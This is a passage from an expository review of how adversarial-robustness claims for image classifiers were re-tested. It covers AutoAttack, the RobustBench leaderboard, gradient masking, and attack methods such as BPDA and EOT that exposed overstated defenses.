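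Chen and Gu's attack uses only the model's output label, not its scores or gradients. It starts from a direction in which every color value moves by the same amount, and measures how far the image must move before its label changes. Then it reverses the direction for one block of pixels at a time, using smaller and smaller blocks, and keeps each reversal that shortens the distance. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image.

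| Defense | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under RayS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 50.6% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 46.9% |

PGD did better than RayS on the first two defenses in the table, as expected of an attack with full access to the model. On the other three, the share of images for which RayS found adversarial examples was 18 to 28 percentage points higher than PGD's, which suggests gradient masking. These three looked like the best of the five defenses under PGD but were the worst under RayS.

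Chen and Gu attribute PGD's failure to the loss it uses. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model assigns to the true class. That probability can be the same for two altered images even if the first has a close runner-up and the second has the remaining probability spread over many classes. The first image is closer to being misclassified, but both have the same loss.

Croce and Hein's results support this explanation. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss is roughly equivalent to a carefully run conventional test. On the 16 CIFAR-10 models with small gaps, average robust accuracy under this attack was within 0.1 points of the reported average, though individual models differed by up to 3.9 points. Under the full AutoAttack, the average was 3.0 points lower than reported. For six of the nine models with large gaps, accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD was also within 4 points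 of the reported figure, and for five of those six it was higher. But under the full AutoAttack, the same six models were between 11.5 and 40.0 points below their reported figures.

The developers of these six defenses had therefore tested them about as hard with a conventional attack as the other developers had tested theirs. The same kind of test missed adversarial examples for about 3% of images on one set of models and for 12% to 40% on the other. Someone reading a new claim therefore can't tell how large the error is from a description of the attack alone, because the error also depends on the defense.

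The remaining three models with large gaps had other problems. Mustafa and colleagues reported 32.32% robust accuracy for their model, and Chan and colleagues reported 15.5% for theirs, but Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced these figures to 8.16% and 2.06%. A better conventional test would therefore have exposed both gaps. The third model, a 110-layer network by Pang and colleagues, had gradients that vanished under cross-entropy loss.

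Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, run alone, found lower accuracy than the paper reported in 21 of the 49 entries. With the targeted DLR loss, it did so in 45. FAB found lower accuracy in 39 entries and Square Attack in 17, including all nine on handwritten digits. Most papers would have reported lower accuracy if their attacks had used the DLR loss and targeted specific wrong classes.

### Two warning signs in the original figures

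A defender can compare two losses without knowing AutoAttack's other parts. On the six CIFAR-10 models just described, robust accuracy was 14 to 40 points higher under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss than with targeted DLR loss. The difference was below 4 points on 15 of the 16 models with small gaps. It was 8.4 points on the other, by Ding and colleagues, which also had the largest gap of the 16, at 5.7 points.

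High accuracy on unmodified images was also a warning sign of a large gap. Nine of the 25 models scored 89% or more on these images, and eight of those nine had gaps over 15 points. The exception was the model by Carmon and colleagues, which had extra training data. Of the 16 models below 89%, only one had a gap over 10 points. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unmodified images somewhat, so a model that had kept nearly all of it had often not become robust.

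This second sign has since become much less useful. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a 2023 model with 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy, and no model in the 2020 study came close to that combination.

### The randomized models

The nine randomized entries had larger gaps, with a median of 22.6 points and a mean of 21.6. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven and more than 25 for three.

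The results for randomized defenses are weaker evidence than those for deterministic ones. Croce and colleagues point out that robust accuracy is defined differently for a randomized model. The nine randomized entries also come from only three papers. The model by Wang and colleagues lost 5.9 points. A defense by Yang and colleagues lost 26.5 points with adversarial training and 22.6 without it. Those two results are based on 1,000 images because the defense is slow to run.

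The other six entries are three versions of one model by Grathwohl and colleagues, each at two radii. Their paper showed results at these radii only as plotted curves, so Croce and Hein estimated the reported figures from tables in a later version of the paper. They attacked only one of the three model versions and tried the resulting images on the other two. Attacking each version directly might have found more adversarial examples.

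### What happened to the highest claims

The natural reference point for new robustness figures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the released model of Mądry and colleagues, which had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04% and scored 44.04% on re-test. Of the other 24 models, 16 had reported accuracies above 47.04%. On re-test, nine of those 16 still scored higher than the Mądry model and seven scored lower. None of the eight models with lower reported accuracies overtook it.

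For the nine that stayed ahead, the lead was about as large as claimed. They beat the Mądry model by an average of 7.6 points in the reported figures and 7.9 points in the re-tested ones. The original tests had overstated the robustness of the new models and the Mądry model by similar amounts, so most of the error canceled out. One of the nine is only narrowly ahead, though, by 0.8 points, and Croce and Hein had retrained that model.

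The models with the highest reported robustness did much worse when re-tested, and four of the top five fell below the Mądry model. Two of those four are networks that Wang and Zhang trained with a method they called bilateral adversarial training.

| Defense | Reported | Re-tested | Rank by reported figure | Rank after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
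| Bilateral adversarial training, one network | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, another network | 58.6% | 29.35% | 5 | 21 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

Reported robust accuracy is too high by whatever the test missed, so choosing the models with the highest figures favors those with the largest errors as well as those that are most robust. Suppose ten defenses all have a true robust accuracy of 45%, and the tests overstate nine of them by 3 points and the tenth by 20. The nine would report 48% and the tenth 65%, so the tenth would rank first only because its test was the worst.

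When errors in reported robustness vary more than true robustness does, most of the top-ranked models will owe their rank to error. On CIFAR-10, the gap between reported and re-tested robustness averaged 25.7 points for the five models with the highest reported figures and 7.9 points for the other 20. Among the 16 models reported to beat the Mądry model, the rank correlation between reported and re-tested robustness was −0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only 16 models, this is indistinguishable from zero.

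### How far these numbers can be generalized

Some of the small gaps may be due to chance. Some of the original papers tested on only a subset of the test set, while Croce and Hein used all of it except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a single gap of two or three points. Chance can't explain the overall pattern, because it would have raised about as many figures as it lowered, and 48 of the 49 went down.

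The 49 deterministic entries come from 32 papers, counting one software library as a paper. Because entries from the same paper are not independent evidence, the gaps were also averaged within each paper first. This gives a median of 4.1 points and a mean of 11.7, close to the figures for single entries. The 13 large gaps come from ten of the 32 papers, or 31%. Leading conferences had accepted eight of those ten, and the other two were the only rejected submissions in the study.

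Retraining can also change the result, because a retrained model may be less robust than the one the defenders tested. The largest gap, 64.25 points for a digit model by Taghanaki and colleagues, comes from one of the three retrained models. Without those three, the median gap stays at 3.9 points and the mean falls from 10.6 to 9.4.

CIFAR-10 under an L-infinity limit accounts for 31 of the 49 entries and 12 of the 13 large gaps, so the study can't show how often large gaps occur on bigger images or under other limits. The six L2 entries had no gap over 7 points, but they came from only five groups. The share of claims that survived also depends on the cutoff chosen for how large a loss still counts as survival.

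A stronger re-test would have made some of the gaps larger. With the longer Square Attack search described earlier, the gap for Xiao and colleagues' model grows from 33.9 points to about 44. Yao, Bielik and colleagues later wrote a program that searches for an attack suited to each defense, and it outperformed AutoAttack in a test on 24 defenses.

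## What a public leaderboard changed

Croce and Hein's study covered defenses published up to 2020. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of their work, applies the same test, AutoAttack, to newer models. An earlier site, RobustML, listed robustness claims next to outside evaluations, but it depended on volunteers to attack each defense, and Croce and colleagues write that this didn't happen often enough. They therefore run AutoAttack on every model as a baseline and invite others to improve on the result.

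The leaderboard's main list, which covers CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, grew from 63 models in 2021 to 98 in April 2026. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 186 models across this list and three others, which cover CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 under an L2 limit.

### How a model gets onto the list

Developers must supply a copy of the trained model, which the maintainers can keep private, and a public paper describing their technique. The maintainers then run AutoAttack on the model. Developers who haven't shared the model can get a temporary entry by running AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers mark such an entry "unverified" and may remove it if the developers never share the model.

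Each RobustBench entry has two robustness figures. The "AutoAttack" column gives the result of the standard test, and the "best known" column gives the lowest accuracy the maintainers have recorded from any evaluation. Entries are ranked by the best known figure. Adversarial interpolation would be eighth today with the 68.7% robust accuracy its developers reported in 2019, but it is 89th, with 36.45%.

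Another column marks models whose robustness AutoAttack may have overestimated. The software flags a model when Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. That is more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and it suggests gradient masking. Croce and colleagues chose this rule after Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' model by more than 10 further points.

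### Defenses that the rules exclude

RobustBench accepts only models that a standard test can evaluate reliably. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- **Usable gradients.** The model's output must generally respond to small changes in the input. If a defense rounds each color value to a few levels, most small changes have no effect and the gradient is zero. Attacks that use only scores still work but are usually weaker, and attacks that replace the rounding with a smooth approximation are hard to standardize.
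- **No randomness.** The same image must always give the same output. Averaging gradients over many runs often overcomes random noise, but not always. The prediction can also change from run to run, so robust accuracy no longer has its usual definition.
- **No optimization loop at inference.** Some defenses solve an optimization problem for each image before they classify it. Computing gradients through all the steps of that process is very difficult or expensive, and attackers usually have to write special losses for each defense.

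The maintainers make an exception to the leaderboard's rules for defenses with provable guarantees. They argue that other defenses that break the rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

The figures in the previous section support the rule on randomness. Croce and Hein's nine randomized entries had a median gap of 22.6 points, compared with 3.9 for the deterministic ones. Later defenses based on diffusion purification have had the same problem. They add noise to an image, then use an image-generating model to remove it along with any adversarial change. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, reviews a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues in which the robustness of these defenses collapsed once the attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws. Taking a majority vote over several runs did not prevent this.

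The leaderboard is therefore little help in judging how far to trust a new robustness claim for a randomized or purifying defense. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions may bias the list, but they preferred a reliable evaluation to one open to every defense.

### The gap once developers run AutoAttack themselves

By 2021 the leading developers were testing their models with AutoAttack plus MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. They reported robust accuracies of 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58% for the top three CIFAR-10 models. The maintainers ran only AutoAttack and got 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64%. These figures were higher by two, one and six images out of 10,000 because the developers had used the stronger test.

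The April 2026 list has 12 models for which the developers' own evaluation gave the lowest known accuracy. For 11 of them, it was between 0.01 and 0.13 points below AutoAttack's figure, and for the twelfth it was 0.37 points below. For the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at the same radius, the developers' figures were a median of 4.0 points above AutoAttack's. The 12 are a favorable selection, though, because the leaderboard has no column for the robustness reported in the original paper, so a developer's figure appears only if it is lower than AutoAttack's.

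A small gap is also expected when both sides use the same attack. If the developers and the maintainers both run AutoAttack, the missed shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ are nearly equal and the gap is close to zero, even if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for 50% of the images. Agreement with the leaderboard therefore shows that a result is reproducible, but other attacks are needed to test whether it is close to the true robustness.

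For ordinary adversarially trained models, other attacks have barely lowered the best known robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran their automatically built set of attacks on the leading models of January 2022. It lowered the figures for the top two from 66.56% to 66.53% and from 65.87% to 65.83%, matched the figure for the third, and gave one 0.02 points higher for the fourth. These attacks share components with AutoAttack and could miss the same weaknesses, but the results show no sign of an error of several points.

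The leaderboard still lists 66.56% and 65.87% for those two models, so "best known" means the best result the maintainers have recorded. They also list 59.53% for the model by Carmon and colleagues, although Liu and colleagues cite an earlier attack that reached 59.38%.

Grouping the 98 CIFAR-10 models by the year of publication given on the leaderboard shows where the two columns differ:

| Year | Models | Best known is 0.01 to 0.13 points lower | Best known is over 0.3 points lower | Largest difference |
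|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 11.10 |
| 2021 | 23 | 7 | 1 | 7.08 |
| 2022–2023 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3.14 |

Many of the models may never have been tested with another serious attack, so the zeros don't show that AutoAttack was accurate in those years. The five differences over 0.3 points are more informative. One is for the model by Xiao and colleagues, another is for the twelfth model mentioned above, and three are for defenses that add a component to an already robust model.

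### Additions that seemed to help

Two of those three models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. MeanSparse also appears on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100. The third model, Stable Neural ODE, adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The original models are also on the leaderboard, so readers can see what each addition contributed.

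| Addition | Original model, best known | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, all four additions seemed to raise robust accuracy, by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Those gains disappeared under the best known attacks, and every modified model was 0.4 to 2.4 points less robust than the original. The smaller losses may not be real, because the modified models faced an extra attack that the originals did not.

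The extra attacks were simple. For MeanSparse, the attackers ran Auto-PGD but replaced the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For Stable Neural ODE, they computed perturbations on the original model and applied them to the modified one. The second attack is especially easy to try on other defenses of this type because it needs no code beyond what AutoAttack provides.

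The warning flag appeared for Stable Neural ODE but for neither of the CIFAR-10 models with MeanSparse, probably because Square Attack is much weaker than gradient-based attacks against adversarially trained models. An added component can make the gradients somewhat less useful and reduce the success rate of gradient-based attacks by two or three points without Square Attack overtaking them. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a result is accurate. The leaderboard lists the flag's status as unknown for 31 of the 98 models, all published by 2021.

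Readers of a leaderboard can also take a figure from the wrong column. Bunzel names the first MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, but the list of models that Croce and colleagues publish with their software ranks it second, with 73.10%.

### A high AutoAttack score that did not hold up

The errors in the table above are a few points each, but the error for the ensemble defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan was about 50 points. They compared their results with the leaderboard, where their 72% on CIFAR-10 would have ranked third and their 48% on CIFAR-100 would have ranked first, about 5 points ahead of the leader. But the leaderboard's rules exclude the defense because it adds random noise and shifts to its copies of each image.

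Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which leaves out Square Attack and so can't raise the warning flag.

Their CIFAR-10 figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 128 images, of which the model classified 92 correctly. The standard error is about 4 points. A change of one standard error would move the defense up to first place or down to ninth on the current leaderboard.

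The CIFAR-100 result, from 512 images, shows why randomness makes robust accuracy hard to define. The paper reports 48.2% accuracy under attack, but also 40.6% and 37.3% for the two component attacks. Some altered images probably fooled the model during the attack but were classified correctly when the model ran on them again. If so, the defense was 5 points ahead of the leader by the highest figure, or 5 points behind by the lowest.

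Attacks on the model also produced images that people could recognize as the target class, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that models with this property would be robust. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), the first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation, calls this perhaps even more convincing evidence of robustness than the results under attack.

If the leaderboard accepted randomized models, the 10.9% that Zhang and colleagues found on re-test would rank 94th of 99 on CIFAR-10, and their 13.6% would rank last on CIFAR-100. Fort's preliminary figure of about 20% for a stronger version would rank second to last on CIFAR-100.

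### Overfitting to a standard test

Once a test is public and fixed, developers can use it to choose between versions of a defense. Keeping the version with the best score favors large overestimates of robustness, just as ranking published models by their reported figures does. This happens even if nobody cheats, and it gets worse as developers try more versions.

The development of the ensemble defense shows how this can work. CrossMax adjusts the scores of the combined classifiers in two steps, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it with neither step, with each step alone, and with both steps in either order. At a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% for one order, 0% for the reverse order and at most 4% for the rest. They kept the 22% version. From a similar comparison on the full defense, they concluded that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients. But Zhang and colleagues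 later attacked the model through a copy without CrossMax and showed that much of the apparent benefit had come from making adversarial examples harder to find.

As a precaution, Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the version of AutoAttack for randomized models only at the end and did not tune the defense against it. This gave little protection, because they had used AutoAttack's standard gradient-based attacks during development, and the final test contained closely related attacks.

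Croce and colleagues foresaw this problem, which is one reason they ask for outside evaluations with adaptive attacks. They add that new attacks can overfit too, because researchers often test them on only two well-known models. On the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, the best and second-best attacks in 2021 were only 0.03 points apart.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs each attack on a range of models with the same budget. AttackBench scores each attack by how close it comes to the lowest accuracy that any tested attack reached at each perturbation size. This exposes an attack that works well on only a few models, but it can't reveal adversarial examples that all the attacks miss.

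### The leaderboard in 2026

Researchers still treat RobustBench as the reference. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's current standard tool. But the CIFAR-10 list has no model published after 2024, and a repository record from February 2026 shows that Croce and colleagues had last updated the code 11 months earlier. An AutoAttack score in a paper from 2025 or 2026 may therefore come only from the developers' own test.

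The highest best-known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71% in 2024. Most of this increase is probably real, since AutoAttack and the other recorded attacks agree closely on ordinary adversarially trained models. It is harder to tell how much of it comes from better training methods, because the current leader trained on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes that the models on the list also differ in architecture and training budget, and it cites evidence that training on very large synthetic datasets can make robustness estimates too optimistic.

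## Re-testing a defense with an attack designed for it

AutoAttack runs the same way on every defense. A re-tester can get a tighter estimate of robustness by studying one defense and writing an attack for it, as Zhang and colleagues did for the ensemble defense. Since 2017, researchers have done this for several groups of published defenses and found most of them much less robust than reported, even when the developers had designed their own attacks.

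### How a hand-built re-test proceeds

Papers that break a defense usually show only the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues instead described every stage of their re-tests of 13 defenses, including the failed attempts. They followed roughly the same steps each time:

1. Read the paper and source code for reasons why the original test might have missed adversarial examples.
2. Check those reasons with simple experiments, such as running PGD for more steps.
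3. Write a loss that gradient descent can raise easily, and that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
4. Run the attack, find out why it fails on some images, and revise it.

For the set of three networks by Pang and colleagues, a better search was enough. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method that would hide gradients, but some of the reported results looked odd. For example, the defense appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model. The developers had used only ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the radius long, so the attack could travel one radius at most. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack bit by bit on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.01:

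| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

The different attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong, then moves along the decision boundary toward the original.

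A longer search doesn't help if the attack maximizes the wrong loss. Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class. Their classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. They tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 4 and the best wrong class scores 1. If the attack adds 5 to both, the loss rises from 1 to 6, but the true class still wins by 9 to 6. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score relative to the highest of the others, and repeated this for each wrong class. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered it by only about one more point, which is partly why they thought a much stronger attack was unlikely.

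Reading the code can also reveal faults that the paper doesn't mention. Verma and Swami combined many small classifiers using an error-correcting code. Their software applied an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically but make the computed gradients unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations from the attack and changed the loss, accuracy fell from a reported 57% to below 20%. They then aimed at each wrong class in turn and restarted the attack, which brought accuracy below 5%.

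### Getting a gradient through a blocked layer

Most hand-built attacks still follow gradients, so they need a way past any layer that blocks gradients. A gradient-based attack runs the network forward to compute the output, then works backward from the loss to the image, multiplying the slopes of the layers along the way. If a layer rounds its input, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is zero too. Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get past such layers.

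BPDA approximates the blocked layer with a smooth function $g$. The attack runs the real layer on the forward pass and uses the gradient of $g$ on the backward pass, so the predictions come from the real defense and only the gradient is approximate.

Many defenses clean the image with some function $p$ before passing it to a classifier $f$. The cleaned image resembles the original, so the simplest stand-in for $p$ is a function that changes nothing:

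$$\nabla_x f(p(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=p(\hat{x})}.$$

With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one. Suppose a defense rounds color values to the nearest 0.1, and one value is 0.43. The classifier receives 0.4, even if the attacker changes 0.43 slightly. BPDA uses the slope of the classifier's loss at 0.4. If that slope indicates that a higher value would raise the loss, the attack keeps increasing 0.43 until it passes 0.45 and the classifier receives 0.5.

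The stand-in doesn't have to be exact, but an inexact one makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Keeping the real layer in the forward pass also matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defense and failed completely against another.

BPDA stops working when no smooth function closely approximates the part of a defense that blocks gradients. A detector by Hu and colleagues rejects an image if changing the model's prediction takes too many gradient steps or if random noise changes the prediction. Its developers tried to evade both checks with a four-part loss and BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method. They drew a line from the original image to an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence, then searched along it for a point far enough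 from the decision boundary to withstand noise but close enough to pass the step count. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

Some defenses run an optimization loop on each image, and gradients can vanish or explode when backpropagated through it. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by searching only among images the loop would leave unchanged. They write the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is smooth and produces only such images, and search over $z$.

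### Averaging over a defense's randomness

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is the gradient averaging that AutoAttack uses on randomized models. It looks for an image that fools the model on average over the defense's random choices. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so for a classifier $f_r$ with random choices $r$, the attack makes $n$ separate draws and averages their gradients:

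$$\hat{g}=\frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x)+\nabla_x f_{r_2}(x)+\dots+\nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n}.$$

An Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attack draws new random transformations at every step, so that it doesn't overfit to a few of them. Xie and colleagues had defended an ImageNet classifier by randomly resizing and padding each image. They reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and considered an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

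Testing a defense may require both BPDA and gradient averaging. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, randomly deletes pixels and then reconstructs the image. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked it with BPDA alone, as its developers had, and got similar results, with 35% accuracy for the basic model and 50% for an adversarially trained version. When they also averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%.

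EOT doesn't make up for a badly chosen goal, as attacks on a detector by Roth and colleagues show. The detector adds noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. Ordinary PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong class, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop unusually close to the decision boundary. The detector can recognize both. When Roth and colleagues combined PGD with EOT, it still caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal, altering each image until its logits matched those of a real image from another class. This alone cut detection to 17%, and adding EOT cut it to 0%.

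### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers from the previous year. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use, and Carlini and Wagner broke all ten by choosing a suitable loss for each. The detectors looked for differences that their developers believed set adversarial examples apart from natural images, but an attacker who knows which differences a detector looks for can avoid them.

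Athalye and colleagues came closer to surveying a whole field by examining every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. There were nine, including one that its developers had presented as a way to study adversarial examples rather than as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. The researchers fully circumvented six of these and partly circumvented the seventh. The remaining two, both forms of adversarial training, kept their reported robustness.

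| Defense | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | over 60% | 0% |

Only four of the nine papers had complete public code, so Athalye and colleagues rebuilt defenses themselves, and a rebuilt defense may be weaker than the original. They also used a newer version of PixelDefend's image model. But small differences are unlikely to explain losses of 30 to 60 points.

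The seventh defense, Defense-GAN, replaces an image of a handwritten digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can itself produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The real defense finds the closest image only approximately, which interferes with the attack. Their best attack succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy may therefore be due more to the limits of the attack than to the strength of the defense.

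PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model to remove adversarial changes before classification. Diffusion purification, described in the previous section, does the same with newer models. When Kassis and colleagues re-tested it in 2025, they too needed correct gradients and enough random draws.

### Warning signs in the original results

Some of the original papers contained evidence against their own claims. Thermometer encoding turns each color value into a string of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A model using this encoding and adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against an attack with full access to the model, but only 67% against adversarial examples copied from a different model. An attacker with full access can also use the copied examples, so the 80% was too high.

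Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient-based attack isn't working properly:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
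- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate.

The error-correcting defense by Verma and Swami showed the third sign. It kept nearly 40% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, on a scale where colors run from 0 to 1. At that radius an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, which the classifier gives a single label that is right for only 10% of CIFAR-10 images. Verma and Swami still took the falling accuracy curve as evidence that their defense was not masking gradients.

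These checks can find a problem but can't rule one out, because they depend on how strong the comparison attack is. If the gradient-free attack is also weak, it won't do better than the gradient-based one.

### Thirteen defenses whose developers had mostly tried adaptive attacks

Developers responded to these results by testing more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested 13 recent defenses to see whether the better tests had produced reliable figures.

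Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defenses, each based on a different idea and published at one of the three main machine-learning conferences. If two defenses seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the team included only one. They reported results for every defense they chose, and their attacks lowered the robustness of all 13. The developers of 12 confirmed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

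| Defense | Claimed | Re-tested | Same or similar model without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | not given |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Yin and colleagues, a base classifier plus detectors | 30% | 11% | not given |
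| Yin and colleagues, detectors only | 55% | 37% | not given |

A defense counted as "circumvented" here may still have accuracy above zero. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy, but its base model had 42.5% without it, so nearly all of the claimed improvement of about 15 points disappeared. For two other defenses, Tramèr and colleagues compared the size of the change an attacker needs. An image-compression defense for handwritten digits failed after a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model. A detector for speech recognition raised the median change needed from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

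The developers' attacks had often failed because the developers copied an attack that had broken an earlier defense without checking whether it suited the new one. Other attacks failed because they combined so many goals in one loss that gradient descent couldn't meet them all. In every case, Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler attack than the original paper had, and they needed no new techniques. They concluded that developers had adequate tools but applied them badly.

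These results show that a defense's success against its own developers' adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness. They don't show what share of published defenses would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses to illustrate different ideas instead of sampling at random. The evidence also comes from a small group of specialists, one of whom, Nicholas Carlini, took part in the 2017, 2018 and 2020 studies.

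### Why adding a defense can weaken adversarial training

Three of the re-tested defenses lowered robust accuracy when added to adversarial training. Thermometer encoding lowered it from about 50% to 30%, ME-Net from over 40% to 32%, and k-Winners-Take-All to almost zero.

Adversarial training depends on finding strong adversarial examples. If a defense added to it hides gradients, the attack used in training finds only weak examples, and the model never learns to withstand stronger ones. The original test usually misses the same strong examples, so the model does well on it. Developers then report that the two methods work better together, although the combination is less robust than adversarial training alone.

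A reader can guard against this by asking for adversarial training alone as the baseline, with each model tested by an attack adapted to it. ME-Net would have looked useful next to an undefended classifier, because 32% is much higher than that classifier would score.

### Defenses that adapt at test time and defenses for graphs

Some later defenses run an optimization at prediction time to change the image or the model for each input. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested a representative selection of these defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). None was significantly more robust than a fixed model. Some made the underlying model less robust, and all of them increased the computation needed for each prediction. RobustBench excludes these defenses because of their optimization loops, so a hand-built re-test is the main way to check them.

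Graph neural networks classify items partly by their links to other items, such as citations between papers, and an attacker can add or remove links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defenses from major conferences and journals and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack.

Mujkanovic and colleagues wrote custom attacks for seven of the 49 defenses, chosen to cover the main types. All seven were less robust than reported, and some did worse than an undefended network. The accuracy of one defense, SVD-GCN, fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. The other 42 may have similar problems, but the researchers did not test them with custom attacks.

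They also turned the altered graphs from their attacks into a reusable test. The test is quick to run, and a new defense that fails it isn't robust. A defense that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it, because these graphs were made to defeat other defenses.

### k-Winners-Take-All under successive tests

Several groups have tested k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), a defense whose robust accuracy AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Xiao and colleagues proposed it in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) with the stated aim of destroying the gradients that attackers use.

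k-WTA is an activation function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer's output and sets the rest to zero. With $k=2$, the values 5, 3, 2.99 and 1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises 2.99 to 3.01, they become 5, 0, 3.01 and 0. The next layer receives a very different input, and the network's output can jump. The developers proved that in wide layers, small changes to the input are very likely to alter which values are kept. A gradient describes the output's behavior only within the small range before the next jump, so it is nearly useless for finding adversarial examples further away.

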